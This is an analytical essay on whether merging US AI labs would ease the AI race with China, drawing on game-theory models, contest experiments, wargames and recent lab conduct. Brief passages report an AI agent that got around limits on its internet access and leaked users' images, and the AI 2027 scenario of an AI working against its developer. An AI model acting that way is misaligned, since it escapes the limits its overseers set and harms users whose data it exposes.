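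In these models each side chooses its level of safety once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they never go beyond a certain point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They always race until disaster if each thinks the other is quite likely to be a type that never stops.

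In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists model firms that can pause and restart. Restraint is harder to maintain if a firm can hide its newest AI models before deploying them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The economists suggest that both of their economic models might also apply to the United States and China.

Secrecy about a program's capabilities can sometimes reduce risk, but restraint is harder when rivals can't tell whether the program has stopped. It would be difficult for a merged program to prove to China that it had stopped while keeping its capabilities secret.

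### When the laggard gambles

In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, a longer lead never makes the leader less safe. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a longer lead can make a race between states more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period a state can wait or deploy a version of it. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster if the state does not yet understand them well.

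Letting a laggard catch up can make the race safer. A laggard that is very hostile to its rival and has a reasonable chance of success may deploy its best technology immediately, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful that it understood better. In one example, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster on each attempt, compared with 1% for a version one step below its limit.

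The opposite holds when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak. The laggard then waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern with three states. A race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is weak, but a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good.

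The two models disagree because they treat laggards differently. In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins, so a team that is behind has no reason to gamble unless overtaking the leader is worth the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind can still win by deploying first. A merger that extended the American lead would be safest if China became too weak to compete or did not much mind losing. It would be most dangerous if China remained a capable and hostile rival in second place, so the actual size of the American lead matters.

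*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows how partial safety improvements can lead a state to deploy a powerful technology it would otherwise have considered too risky. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. A merged program that made its best models somewhat safer, but not safe enough, could increase the overall risk by encouraging their use.

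*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up pursuing one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### When states would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would choose to pause the development of superintelligence. In the model, a state that pauses is completely safe but slower, while a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the role of luck, and how harmful losing control of the AI would be. Unlike in the Armstrong model, the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of a safe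 victory.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays little part. It shows how bad a catastrophe must be before a state pauses, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The leader has a 95% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| | Either state in an even race | Leader with a long lead | Laggard far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.9 |
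| Pauses even if the other races | 8.9 | 0 | 17.7 |

In an even race, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 both pause whatever they expect the other to do. When one state has a long lead, it always pauses, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races unless the harm is above 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to about 19%.

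Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is 3, and a merger turns an even race into one with a long American lead. Before the merger, the United States and China could have trusted each other and avoided all risk, or raced and faced a 15% chance of catastrophe. After the merger, the United States pauses and China races, which gives a risk of about 3%. If the harm is 5, both pause after the merger, even without trust. In this model, a long lead is therefore fairly good for safety, provided the leader uses it to pause.

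A smaller advantage from winning also makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe victory, the first threshold in an even race falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern is growing, but not that any government's estimate has passed one of these thresholds.

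*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a shared catastrophe does not deter racing, because each side suffers it whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a side compares its options. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues partly support this. In an even race against a rival that keeps racing, halving the role of luck raises the catastrophic harm needed to make a state pause from 8.9 to about 53. With no luck, pausing would only hand victory to the reckless side and prevent nothing. A shared catastrophe deters racing when one side's restraint can lower the risk, either because the other side responds or because the careful side might still win.

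In Roussel and colleagues' model, a moratorium means slow and perfectly safe development rather than a complete stop, because one state always wins even when both pause. Such a pause is easier to accept than giving up superintelligence, especially for the leader. They leave races with more than two players to future work, so their model describes the contest between two countries but not the rivalry among American labs that a merger would end.

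## Models of what happens when contestants merge

Contest models can include several American labs and a foreign rival, so unlike a model with only two states, they can show how the rival would react if the labs merged. In these models, rivals spend effort to win a prize, and more effort brings a better chance of winning. *An Introduction to Contests* gives sports and patent races as examples. For AI developers, effort could mean money, chips or researchers' time.

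### Four American labs and one Chinese rival

In the standard version, a player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort. If a player spends *x*, the others together spend *Y* and the prize is worth *V*, the player expects to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)². The player keeps adding effort until this gain equals 1, the cost of the unit. When *n* identical players all do this, each spends

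(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

Total effort is then (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, and each player expects a net gain of *V*/*n*².

The table applies this to four American labs and one equally capable Chinese developer. In the last column, the government's involvement makes the prize 60% more valuable to both sides.

| | Before the merger | After the merger | After, with a larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| American effort | 0.64*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.40*V* |
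| Chinese effort | 0.16*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.40*V* |
| Total effort | 0.80*V* | 0.50*V* | 0.80*V* |
| American chance of winning | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The merger cuts total effort by more than a third, but the Chinese developer's effort rises by more than half because the Americans have slowed down. An extra unit of Chinese effort raises the developer's chance of winning more against a single program that spends 0.25*V* than against four labs that spend 0.64*V* between them.

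In this model, no contestant is alarmed until the prize grows, whereas in the usual relocation argument the merger itself alarms China. If the merged program kept spending 0.64*V*, China's best response would still be 0.16*V*, and the merger would change nothing. The model therefore predicts a calmer race only if the United States accepts a fall in its chance of winning from 80% to 50%.

A company values winning for the profits, while a government may value it more because it also wants military power and fears losing it to an enemy. If both governments value winning 60% more than the companies did, total effort returns to 0.8*V*, with China contributing half. If only China values it 60% more, China spends 0.38*V* and the United States 0.24*V*, so total effort stays below 0.8*V*. Nobody has measured how much more a government would value winning than a company does, but 60% does not seem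 like a large difference.

### Effort and carelessness

A fall in total effort does not necessarily mean a fall in racing pressure, because a lab can put in more effort without taking less care. It can buy chips and hire researchers while testing its models as thoroughly as before, and a lab with a small budget can skip tests. The standard contest model also leaves out accidents, unlike the models with safety levels and enmity.

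If we add a shortcut to the example, effort and carelessness can move in opposite directions. Suppose a contestant can skip a safety test, which makes its effort count for 10% more but risks an accident that would destroy the prize if that contestant won. Before the merger, the shortcut would raise a lab's chance of coming first from 20% to 21.6%, so it is worth taking if the risk of an accident is below 7.3%. After the merger, it would raise the program's chance from 50% to 52.4%, so it is worth taking only if the risk is below 4.5%. The same limits apply to the Chinese developer, which works harder after the merger but is more careful, because it has a better chance of winning and so more to lose.

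A more valuable prize can undo some of this. If an accident also causes the winner other damage worth *V*, the limit after the merger is 2.3%. It rises to 2.8% if the prize becomes 60% more valuable.

A merger could also speed up progress while lowering total effort. This would happen if the pace at the frontier depends on the effort of the largest single project, which rises from 0.16*V* to 0.25*V* when the labs merge.

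### The merger paradox

Developers that stay out of a merger can gain more from it than those that join. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that some mergers reduce the joint profits of the firms that merge. The paper uses the Cournot model, in which firms sell the same product, each firm decides how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. A merged firm cuts its output to raise the price. Outsiders get the higher price without cutting their own output, and they respond by producing more.

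In a simple version, the price after costs is 1 minus total output. Each of *n* firms then produces 1/(*n* + 1) units and earns 1/(*n* + 1)². With five firms, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If four of them merge, the merged firm and the outsider each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9. The four partners together earn what they did before, while the outsider doubles its output and quadruples its profit. If only two or three of the five merge, the partners lose money. More generally, Huck, Konrad and Müller's *Merger without Cost Advantages* reports that in the standard model with linear demand and costs, a merger is unprofitable unless a large majority of the firms join.

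The contest model has a similar pattern. The next table shows what happens when some of the five developers merge.

| Number that merge | Their joint gain before | Their joint gain after | Effort of each outsider (0.16*V* before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08*V* | 0.06*V* | 0.19*V* |
| 3 | 0.12*V* | 0.11*V* | 0.22*V* |
| 4 | 0.16*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.25*V* |

A full merger would benefit the four American labs as a group, but each lab would prefer to stay out. If the four share the gain equally, each gets about 0.06*V*, while a lab that stayed out as the other three merged would expect 0.11*V*. Those three would be slightly worse off than if they had never merged, so they would probably not go ahead either. A merged program would therefore need compulsion or generous compensation, even if every lab agreed that the race was wasteful. If one lab stayed out and the others merged anyway, both that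 lab and the Chinese developer would increase their effort.

The Cournot version fits AI products better than it fits the race to a new capability. A merged program that stopped selling cheap models would lose customers to outsiders, who could spend the extra revenue on more research. But a state-led program might not try to raise prices, and then outsiders would not have this reason to expand.

Outsiders also do not always expand. Merging companies often keep the old firms running as subsidiaries, and *Profitable Horizontal Mergers without Cost Advantages* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2004) shows that this can reverse the result. In its model, two firms merge but each unit still pursues its own profit. One unit chooses its output first, and the other sees that choice before making its own. The first unit produces more than it otherwise would because it knows the other will cut back in response.

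With five firms at the start, the merged pair's leading unit produces 2/7 and its other unit produces 1/7. Each outside firm's output falls from 1/6 to 1/7, while total output rises from 5/6 to 6/7. The merged pair's joint profit rises by about a tenth. Huck and colleagues get the same result whether a headquarters sets the order or the units settle it themselves, as long as the market started with at least four firms.

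By analogy, a merged program that left the old labs intact and let them see each other's plans could push ahead faster than the separate labs did, and discourage outsiders. Someone who wanted to beat China would see this as success, but it is the opposite of a slower race.

Some experimental evidence also counts against the paradox. Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007), in *The merger paradox and why aspiration levels let it fail*, found that merged firms in laboratory markets produced significantly more than their competitors, so merging did not lose them money. They attribute this to aspiration levels, roughly the results a firm has come to expect. Officials who inherited four labs' budgets and an 80% chance of winning might be just as reluctant to cut back to 0.25*V*.

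### One team or several

Whether a merger benefits the partners in a contest depends partly on what they do with their old teams. *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) shows that it also depends on the number of contestants and on how strongly effort, rather than luck, determines the winner. *Merger and collusion in contests* (2001) shows that whether partners should keep all their entries or drop some depends on how success varies with effort.

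In the standard model, only total effort counts, so it makes no difference whether the merged program runs one team or four. But research often has diminishing returns, and a second team may succeed with an idea that the first one missed. To represent this, let a team's chance of winning be proportional to the square root of its effort.

| | American effort | Chinese effort | American chance of winning | American joint gain |
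|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate labs | 0.32*V* | 0.08*V* | 80% | 0.48*V* |
| Merged into one team | 0.13*V* | 0.13*V* | 50% | 0.38*V* |
| Merged, with four teams | 0.11*V* | 0.11*V* | 67% | 0.56*V* |

The Americans are now worse off if they merge into a single team, but better off if they merge and keep four teams. Total effort falls from 0.40*V* to 0.25*V* with one team and to 0.22*V* with four. Chinese effort rises in both cases, though by less with four teams.

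A sensible director would keep several teams if nobody knew which approach to AI would work. This assumes the director can make them serve a common goal.

### Contests inside a contest

Members of one side can compete over the spoils while their side competes with another. In *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization*, Wärneryd compares a single government with a federal system, where regions first compete for money and places within the winning region then compete for their part of it. In the model, people waste less on fighting over shares under the federal system.

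In an open contest among four American labs and four Chinese developers for a prize worth *V*, total effort is 0.88*V*. If the two countries compete for the prize first and the winning country's labs then compete for it among themselves, total effort is 0.78*V*, of which only 0.03*V* goes into the contest between the countries. Each lab expects that competing with the other labs in its country would use up much of the prize's value, so it does little to help its country win.

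This result depends on timing. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, points out that dividing the players into groups does not change total effort if the contests between and within groups happen at the same time and effort is equally decisive in each.

The timing matters even more when one side is united. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) models a divided group facing a single rival. The table uses the paper's formulas for a merged program of four competing teams facing a united Chinese rival.

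| | Effort inside the program | Program's effort against China | Chinese effort | Total | Program's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No infighting | 0 | 0.25*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.50*V* | 50% |
| China first, spoils later | 0.04*V* | under 0.01*V* | 0.06*V* | 0.10*V* | 6% |
| Both contests at once | 0.15*V* | 0.04*V* | 0.16*V* | 0.35*V* | 20% |
| Infighting first, then China | 0.19*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.25*V* | 0.69*V* | 50% |

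If the program promised the labs that they could divide the profits after it succeeded, the contest among them would come after the one with China. The two contests would happen at once if teams competed for chips and promotion throughout. If the program began by choosing whose model to build on, the infighting would come first. The winning team would then expect to keep the whole prize and would compete with China as hard as a united program would.

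That last order produces the most effort, 0.69*V*, not far below the 0.8*V* of the unmerged labs. It also assumes that China waits, whereas in another version of the model, a side that puts off the outside contest loses the prize. Dasgupta and Gupta compare this choice with that of the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek, who put fighting the Communists ahead of fighting the Japanese until Japan's invasion forced a truce in 1937.

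Infighting keeps total effort low in the two middle rows mainly because the American side almost gives up. Each team supplies all of its own effort but expects only a fraction of the benefit, so it leaves the work to the others. *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2004) likewise finds that such free-riding tends to make conflicts between alliances less severe. Free-riding would probably be a smaller problem in a merged program than in an alliance, because a director can assign people and chips to the common task.

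### When an outside rival brings peace inside

Many people would expect competition with China to unite a merged program. Münster shows that an outside contest can unite a group without loyalty or leadership, if resources are limited. In his model, each person divides a fixed amount of time between productive work, the contest with the other group and the contest inside their own. The two groups then split their combined output according to how much time each spent competing with the other.

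Under his formulas, two groups of four can spend 75% of their time on infighting, 12.5% on the outside contest and 12.5% on production. If effort becomes three times as decisive in the outside contest, infighting falls to 60%, the outside contest rises to 30% and production falls to 10%. If safety research counts as productive work, a more intense contest with China could reduce infighting within the program and still leave less time for safety.

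Less infighting can also intensify the outside contest. Suppose that, in the original case, each group divides half of its output equally among its members, who fight over only the other half. Infighting again falls to 60%, but the outside contest and production each rise from 12.5% to 20%. Fixing each lab's share of the rewards in advance might therefore help a merged program while increasing the pressure on China.

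The unifying effect disappears when the prize is fixed and no team has a limited budget. Each team can then compete in both contests at once, and making the outside contest more decisive doesn't change how much effort it puts into the inside one. So cohesion would be more likely in a program with a fixed supply of chips than in one whose government paid for whatever each team wanted. In this version, a more valuable prize would increase both kinds of effort, so turning the race into a matter of national survival could also make the teams fight each other harder.

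In these versions, individuals decide how much to contribute to the outside contest. In *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, Münster and Staal (2011) instead let each group decide collectively, before its members divide their remaining resources between production and infighting. When members have plenty left over, they waste some of it on fighting each other. The group can use that part against outsiders without losing any production, so each group puts enough into the outside contest to end its infighting.

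By this logic, a director with firm control of a merged program might keep rival teams from fighting each other by committing their spare chips and staff to the race with China. The stronger the teams' reasons to fight, the more the director would have to commit. An observer who saw no infighting might conclude that the merger had ended the rivalry, when the director had actually redirected it toward China.

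Münster and Staal find that when members decide for themselves how much to contribute to the outside contest, infighting can return if the spoils inside the group are insecure and the incentive to fight outsiders is comparatively weak. A merged program would be in that position if its director could not overrule the former labs, nobody had settled who would own the results, and China seemed too far behind to worry about. A long American lead would then give the teams more time for safety work, but also more freedom to race each other.

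## Experiments, role-playing exercises and scenarios

The contest models assume that each competitor works out how much effort is worth making. People who play such contests for money usually spend more than the models predict, especially when they play in teams.

### Contests for money

In a typical laboratory contest, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to spend on trying to win a prize. Players don't get back what they spend, and a side's chance of winning is its share of total spending, as in the standard contest model. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared individuals with groups of four. In theory, each side should spend a quarter of the prize's value however many members it has, because people in a group can leave the spending to each other. Individuals spent more than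 this, and groups spent much more than individuals.

*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reports that individuals overspent by a median of 72% across 30 experiments, while groups of four spent up to five times the predicted amount. When members could punish teammates who contributed too little, groups spent up to nine times the prediction. Economists disagree about why. Players may enjoy winning, make mistakes, want to do better than their rivals or feel loyal to their group. *Overbidding in contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) still describes overspending as widespread.

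This could change how a merger affects total effort. The table adds overspending to the earlier example, in which four American labs and one Chinese developer compete for a prize worth *V*.

| | Four labs and China | Merged program and China |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends as theory predicts | 0.80*V* | 0.50*V* |
| Everyone overspends by 72% | 1.38*V* | 0.86*V* |
| Overspending rises to three times the prediction after the merger | 1.38*V* | 1.50*V* |

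In the last row, the merger increases total effort. The break-even point is about 2.75 times the prediction, well within the range that groups in experiments reached. But a frontier lab is already a large team, so it may overspend like a group even before a merger, in which case the merger would still reduce total effort. Experiments have found that larger groups spend more in total, but most of the experiments Sheremeta discusses used groups of five or fewer.

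In one experiment in the survey, less competitive players were more willing to form alliances, but alliances that players chose to form tended to compete harder than those the experimenters imposed. A voluntary merger might therefore attract the more cautious labs and still race harder than a compulsory one.

Members also contribute more when the winners divide the prize according to what each contributed. In a contest between a group of three and a group of five for a prize of 150, theory predicts total spending of about 37 if the winners share equally and 262 if they share by contribution. The experiments confirmed the direction of this effect. A merged program would probably get more effort from the former labs if it rewarded them by results than if it gave them fixed shares.

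An experiment by the economist Gerald Eisenkopf is more encouraging for people who want a merged program to slow down. Leaders who benefited from low effort got the lowest effort from their groups, and players were especially attentive to a leader's advice when the leader's own pay was fixed. A salaried director who wanted to go slowly might therefore succeed, whereas separate companies have no common leader to follow. But the experiment also suggests that a director who wanted to beat China could get a lot of effort.

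Sheremeta concludes that more cooperation within groups automatically means more competition between them, so it is usually impossible to improve both. This supports the argument that a merger would move the pressure to race to the contest with China, although letting the two sides talk to each other can calm or even end a contest. The players in these experiments had no safety tests to skip, however, so their overspending is evidence of how much effort rivals put into competing but doesn't show whether they would be careless.

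### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises can include safety, though they measure behavior much less precisely. The largest set of published observations comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Tencent. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and draw lessons from them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

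Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator then decides the results, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, another roll usually determines whether it is safe, and the odds are better if the players have invested in safety.

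Most games had 8 to 12 players from an existing group, such as a university course, a think tank or an AI company. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. About half took place in the United Kingdom.

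States competed directly with each other in "a large minority of games", though Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count. To compete, governments often had to nationalize companies or partner with them, usually late in the game. Chinese governments took over companies more often and more completely than American ones did. The players running China and its technology company often sat at one table and planned together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American governments more often formed partnerships in which the company kept the final decision on deployment, and they very rarely used the Defense Production Act.

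The rules explain part of this difference. An American government that tried to nationalize a company had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts. The standard game also had only two company teams, so there were few American labs to merge. The game is therefore better evidence about government control than about ending domestic rivalry.

Players on the other side rarely accepted defeat. Some team stole model weights or research secrets in almost every game. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place launched digital or military attacks to stop the leader, usually when the leader was about to deploy its most advanced AI. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips was the main reason China acted against Taiwan, including by seizing its chip factories. A few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman predicted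 similar moves by a state that expects to lose the race.

The paper does not compare games with and without takeovers, so it is harder to say whether takeovers caused the attacks. China sometimes attacked when both governments had mostly left the companies alone. American companies tended to lead in those games, but they neglected safety. A Chinese attack was more likely if two American companies were racing each other and ignoring or minimizing safety as a result. In games like that, a merger might have made China less alarmed if the merged program had been more careful.

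Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalization solved the coordination problem most effectively, especially when combined with an international agreement. Few games reached that point, and some of those agreements collapsed after one side deceived the other. When countries agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial AI research capacity cheated.

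Players acting as governments generally took safety more seriously than players acting as companies, which fits the argument that a state has more reason than a company to avoid an accident. Yet no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some players paused development earlier, before AI reached human level, and those games often turned out better. A merged program that intended to use its lead to slow down for safety might be wise to do so well before it had the most advanced AI.

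The same people designed the games, ran them and wrote the paper. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Because they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened, the race itself is not a finding. The players' behavior during the race is more informative, though most of those who played China's leaders came from Europe or North America.

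### RAND's exercises

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, runs shorter exercises about crises involving advanced AI. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. Each run lasted two hours, and the total playing time implies about 13 people per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations.

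The exercise closest to the question of merging is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six runs. The players advise the American president. They first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

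The players disagreed about what to do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

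Many of the players' proposals would have helped the existing companies. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving labs access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies. None of the main recommendations in Predd and colleagues is a merger, so an American national program was not the obvious response to a Chinese one.

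Nobody played China, so the exercise cannot show how Chinese leaders would react to American actions. It is still useful evidence about whether a merger would shift the pressure to the contest with China, because the players faced the reverse situation. They were confronted with a Chinese crash program, and some wanted to race harder in response. If Chinese officials would reason the same way about an American program, a merger could increase the pressure on both countries. But the Chinese program in the exercise had an openly competitive goal and a 12-month deadline, and a merger with a credible commitment to safety might get a different response.

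RAND's other published exercises are less relevant to merging. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, cover four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the same series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Those exercises dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus and the resulting pandemic, a problem of misuse more than of racing.

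RAND researchers have also written scenarios that are not role-played, including eight in *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). In "Cold War 2", decentralized development of AGI strengthens American rivals, especially China. That outcome would be a reason to centralize AI development for national advantage rather than to slow it down.

### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises that helped shape it. In the story, China consolidates first. Its leaders begin to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 because they fear falling behind OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Over the following year, the best Chinese researchers join a group led by the fictional company DeepCent. The United States has not merged its labs at this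 point, so the success of one private company is enough to alarm China.

In the scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's most advanced models in early 2027. The American government tightens security at the company but leaves it in private hands. Later that year, OpenBrain finds signs that its newest AI is working against it, while DeepCent is only about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to slow down, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

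In one ending, the committee continues the race and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to build a safer system. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing American companies' AGI projects and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that pooling American resources would make room for safety work. The contest with China continues after the merger and ends only when the two countries' AI systems negotiate a settlement.

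In the story, consolidation therefore removes some of the pressure to race and moves the rest to the contest with China. It takes away the domestic competitors that could have overtaken OpenBrain during the slowdown, but the Chinese rival was there before the merger and remains afterward. The story also forecasts consolidation in China, but the main Chinese developers are still separate in December 2026. The American half of the story depends on the government agreeing to slow down before it gives one company everyone else's chips. If it handed over the chips first, it might find the larger lead too valuable to give up for a slowdown.

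AI 2027 presents two endings but doesn't report how often players in the exercises merged labs or how their opponents reacted. The exercises also helped shape the story, so the two are not independent evidence.

### How likely these moves are

Exercises can show which moves informed people find natural. Players in Intelligence Rising could try almost anything, and they repeatedly chose to steal research, form national blocs and attack whoever was about to win. A plan for a merged program should be able to cope with each of these moves. But how often players make a move is a poor guide to how likely it is in the real world, because the organizers choose the players, the rules and the starting point. For example, China launched a crash program in all six runs of Two Moonshots because RAND had written one into the scenario.

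*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop whose organizers sorted 35 past American innovations into five groups. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the past developments in AI. Advanced AI could belong to any of these groups, so even a rough estimate of how likely the government is to lead its development depends heavily on which group seems the best comparison. Even the higher figures do not mean that a full merger is likely, because the most common forms of government-led project were consortia and private contracts, which can leave the companies separate and competing.

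## Evidence on rivalry among American companies

The labs' conduct is better evidence of which rivals they respond to than any exercise is. It shows that competition has changed their safety policies. Most of the pressure probably comes from other American companies, because American labs compete for the same researchers, investors and large customers, but nobody has measured how much of it does.

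### Releases, staff and money

Rival models often come out close together. According to the companies' announcements, in November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. In 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra in September. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first in November.

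The close spacing of the American releases doesn't prove that anyone hurried. Companies that buy the same new chips at the same time may finish training at about the same time, and a company can hold back a finished model until a rival announces one. The spacing also doesn't show whether the American companies were responding to each other or to Chinese developers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, before the American releases, and DeepSeek, also Chinese, released V3.2 on December 1, after them.

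The evidence on testing is mixed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company could now improve models more often and had built automated tests to keep up with this "faster cadence", alongside slower examinations by experts. On biological weapons, Anthropic (2026) reported that quick tests could no longer show that its models were safe, and that laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Faster releases can therefore leave a lab with weaker evidence about each model even if it doesn't cut any tests short. But in 2024 Anthropic had lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because three months left too little time for thorough work.

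Signs of pressure on safety staff are also disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Competition for people and money is easier to see. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Anthropic's rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. He also describes Anthropic preparing to list its shares, with two profitable quarters in a row and a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is genuinely worried about AI but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he is not worried enough to delay the listing.

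Chinese developers probably compete little for these engineers and investors, but they do compete for customers by giving models away. Merging the American labs would therefore end most of the bidding for staff and capital, but a merged program that still sold its models would still have to compete with Chinese developers.

### What executives say drives them

The AI companies that met Senator Murphy in 2025 told him they had to beat China. But when executives explain their own safety decisions, they usually cite competitors in general or commercial rivalry. Amodei wrote in January 2026, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that the commercial race between AI companies would make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of AI systems acting on their own. According to Semafor, both he and the head of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, suggested that without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

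Executives have a reason to name different rivals to different audiences. They can effectively cite China to argue against regulation, and other companies to excuse not slowing down alone. Actions that require some sacrifice from them are better evidence of which rival concerns them than their statements are.

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. It later said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). The pause followed several security incidents, including one in which an AI agent got around limits on its internet access and leaked users' images. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, though it had not had such an incident. These decisions show that a lab can stop briefly while its rivals continue, but not that it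 could sustain a long pause.

OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause with staff that month and wanted rival labs to join, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei then published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). If they meant it, mistrust may be the main obstacle to slowing down together. But agreeing in principle is easy, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a pace.

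By Parekh's account, Amodei wants rules that cover every American frontier lab, so that none loses out by slowing down, and he thinks the American lead over authoritarian countries limits how far they can all slow. On this view, a lab can't stop now because of its American rivals, and even if they all stopped together, competition with China would keep the pause short. Some people doubt that China is racing at all. If they are right, American labs could slow down more than Amodei believes.

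Foreign competition can also add to domestic pressure indirectly. Anthropic blamed the slow pace of regulation on a political climate that put competitiveness and economic growth first. If fear of China keeps Congress from regulating the labs, China is part of the reason they keep racing each other. This effect would not show up in a count of which rival each executive mentions.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

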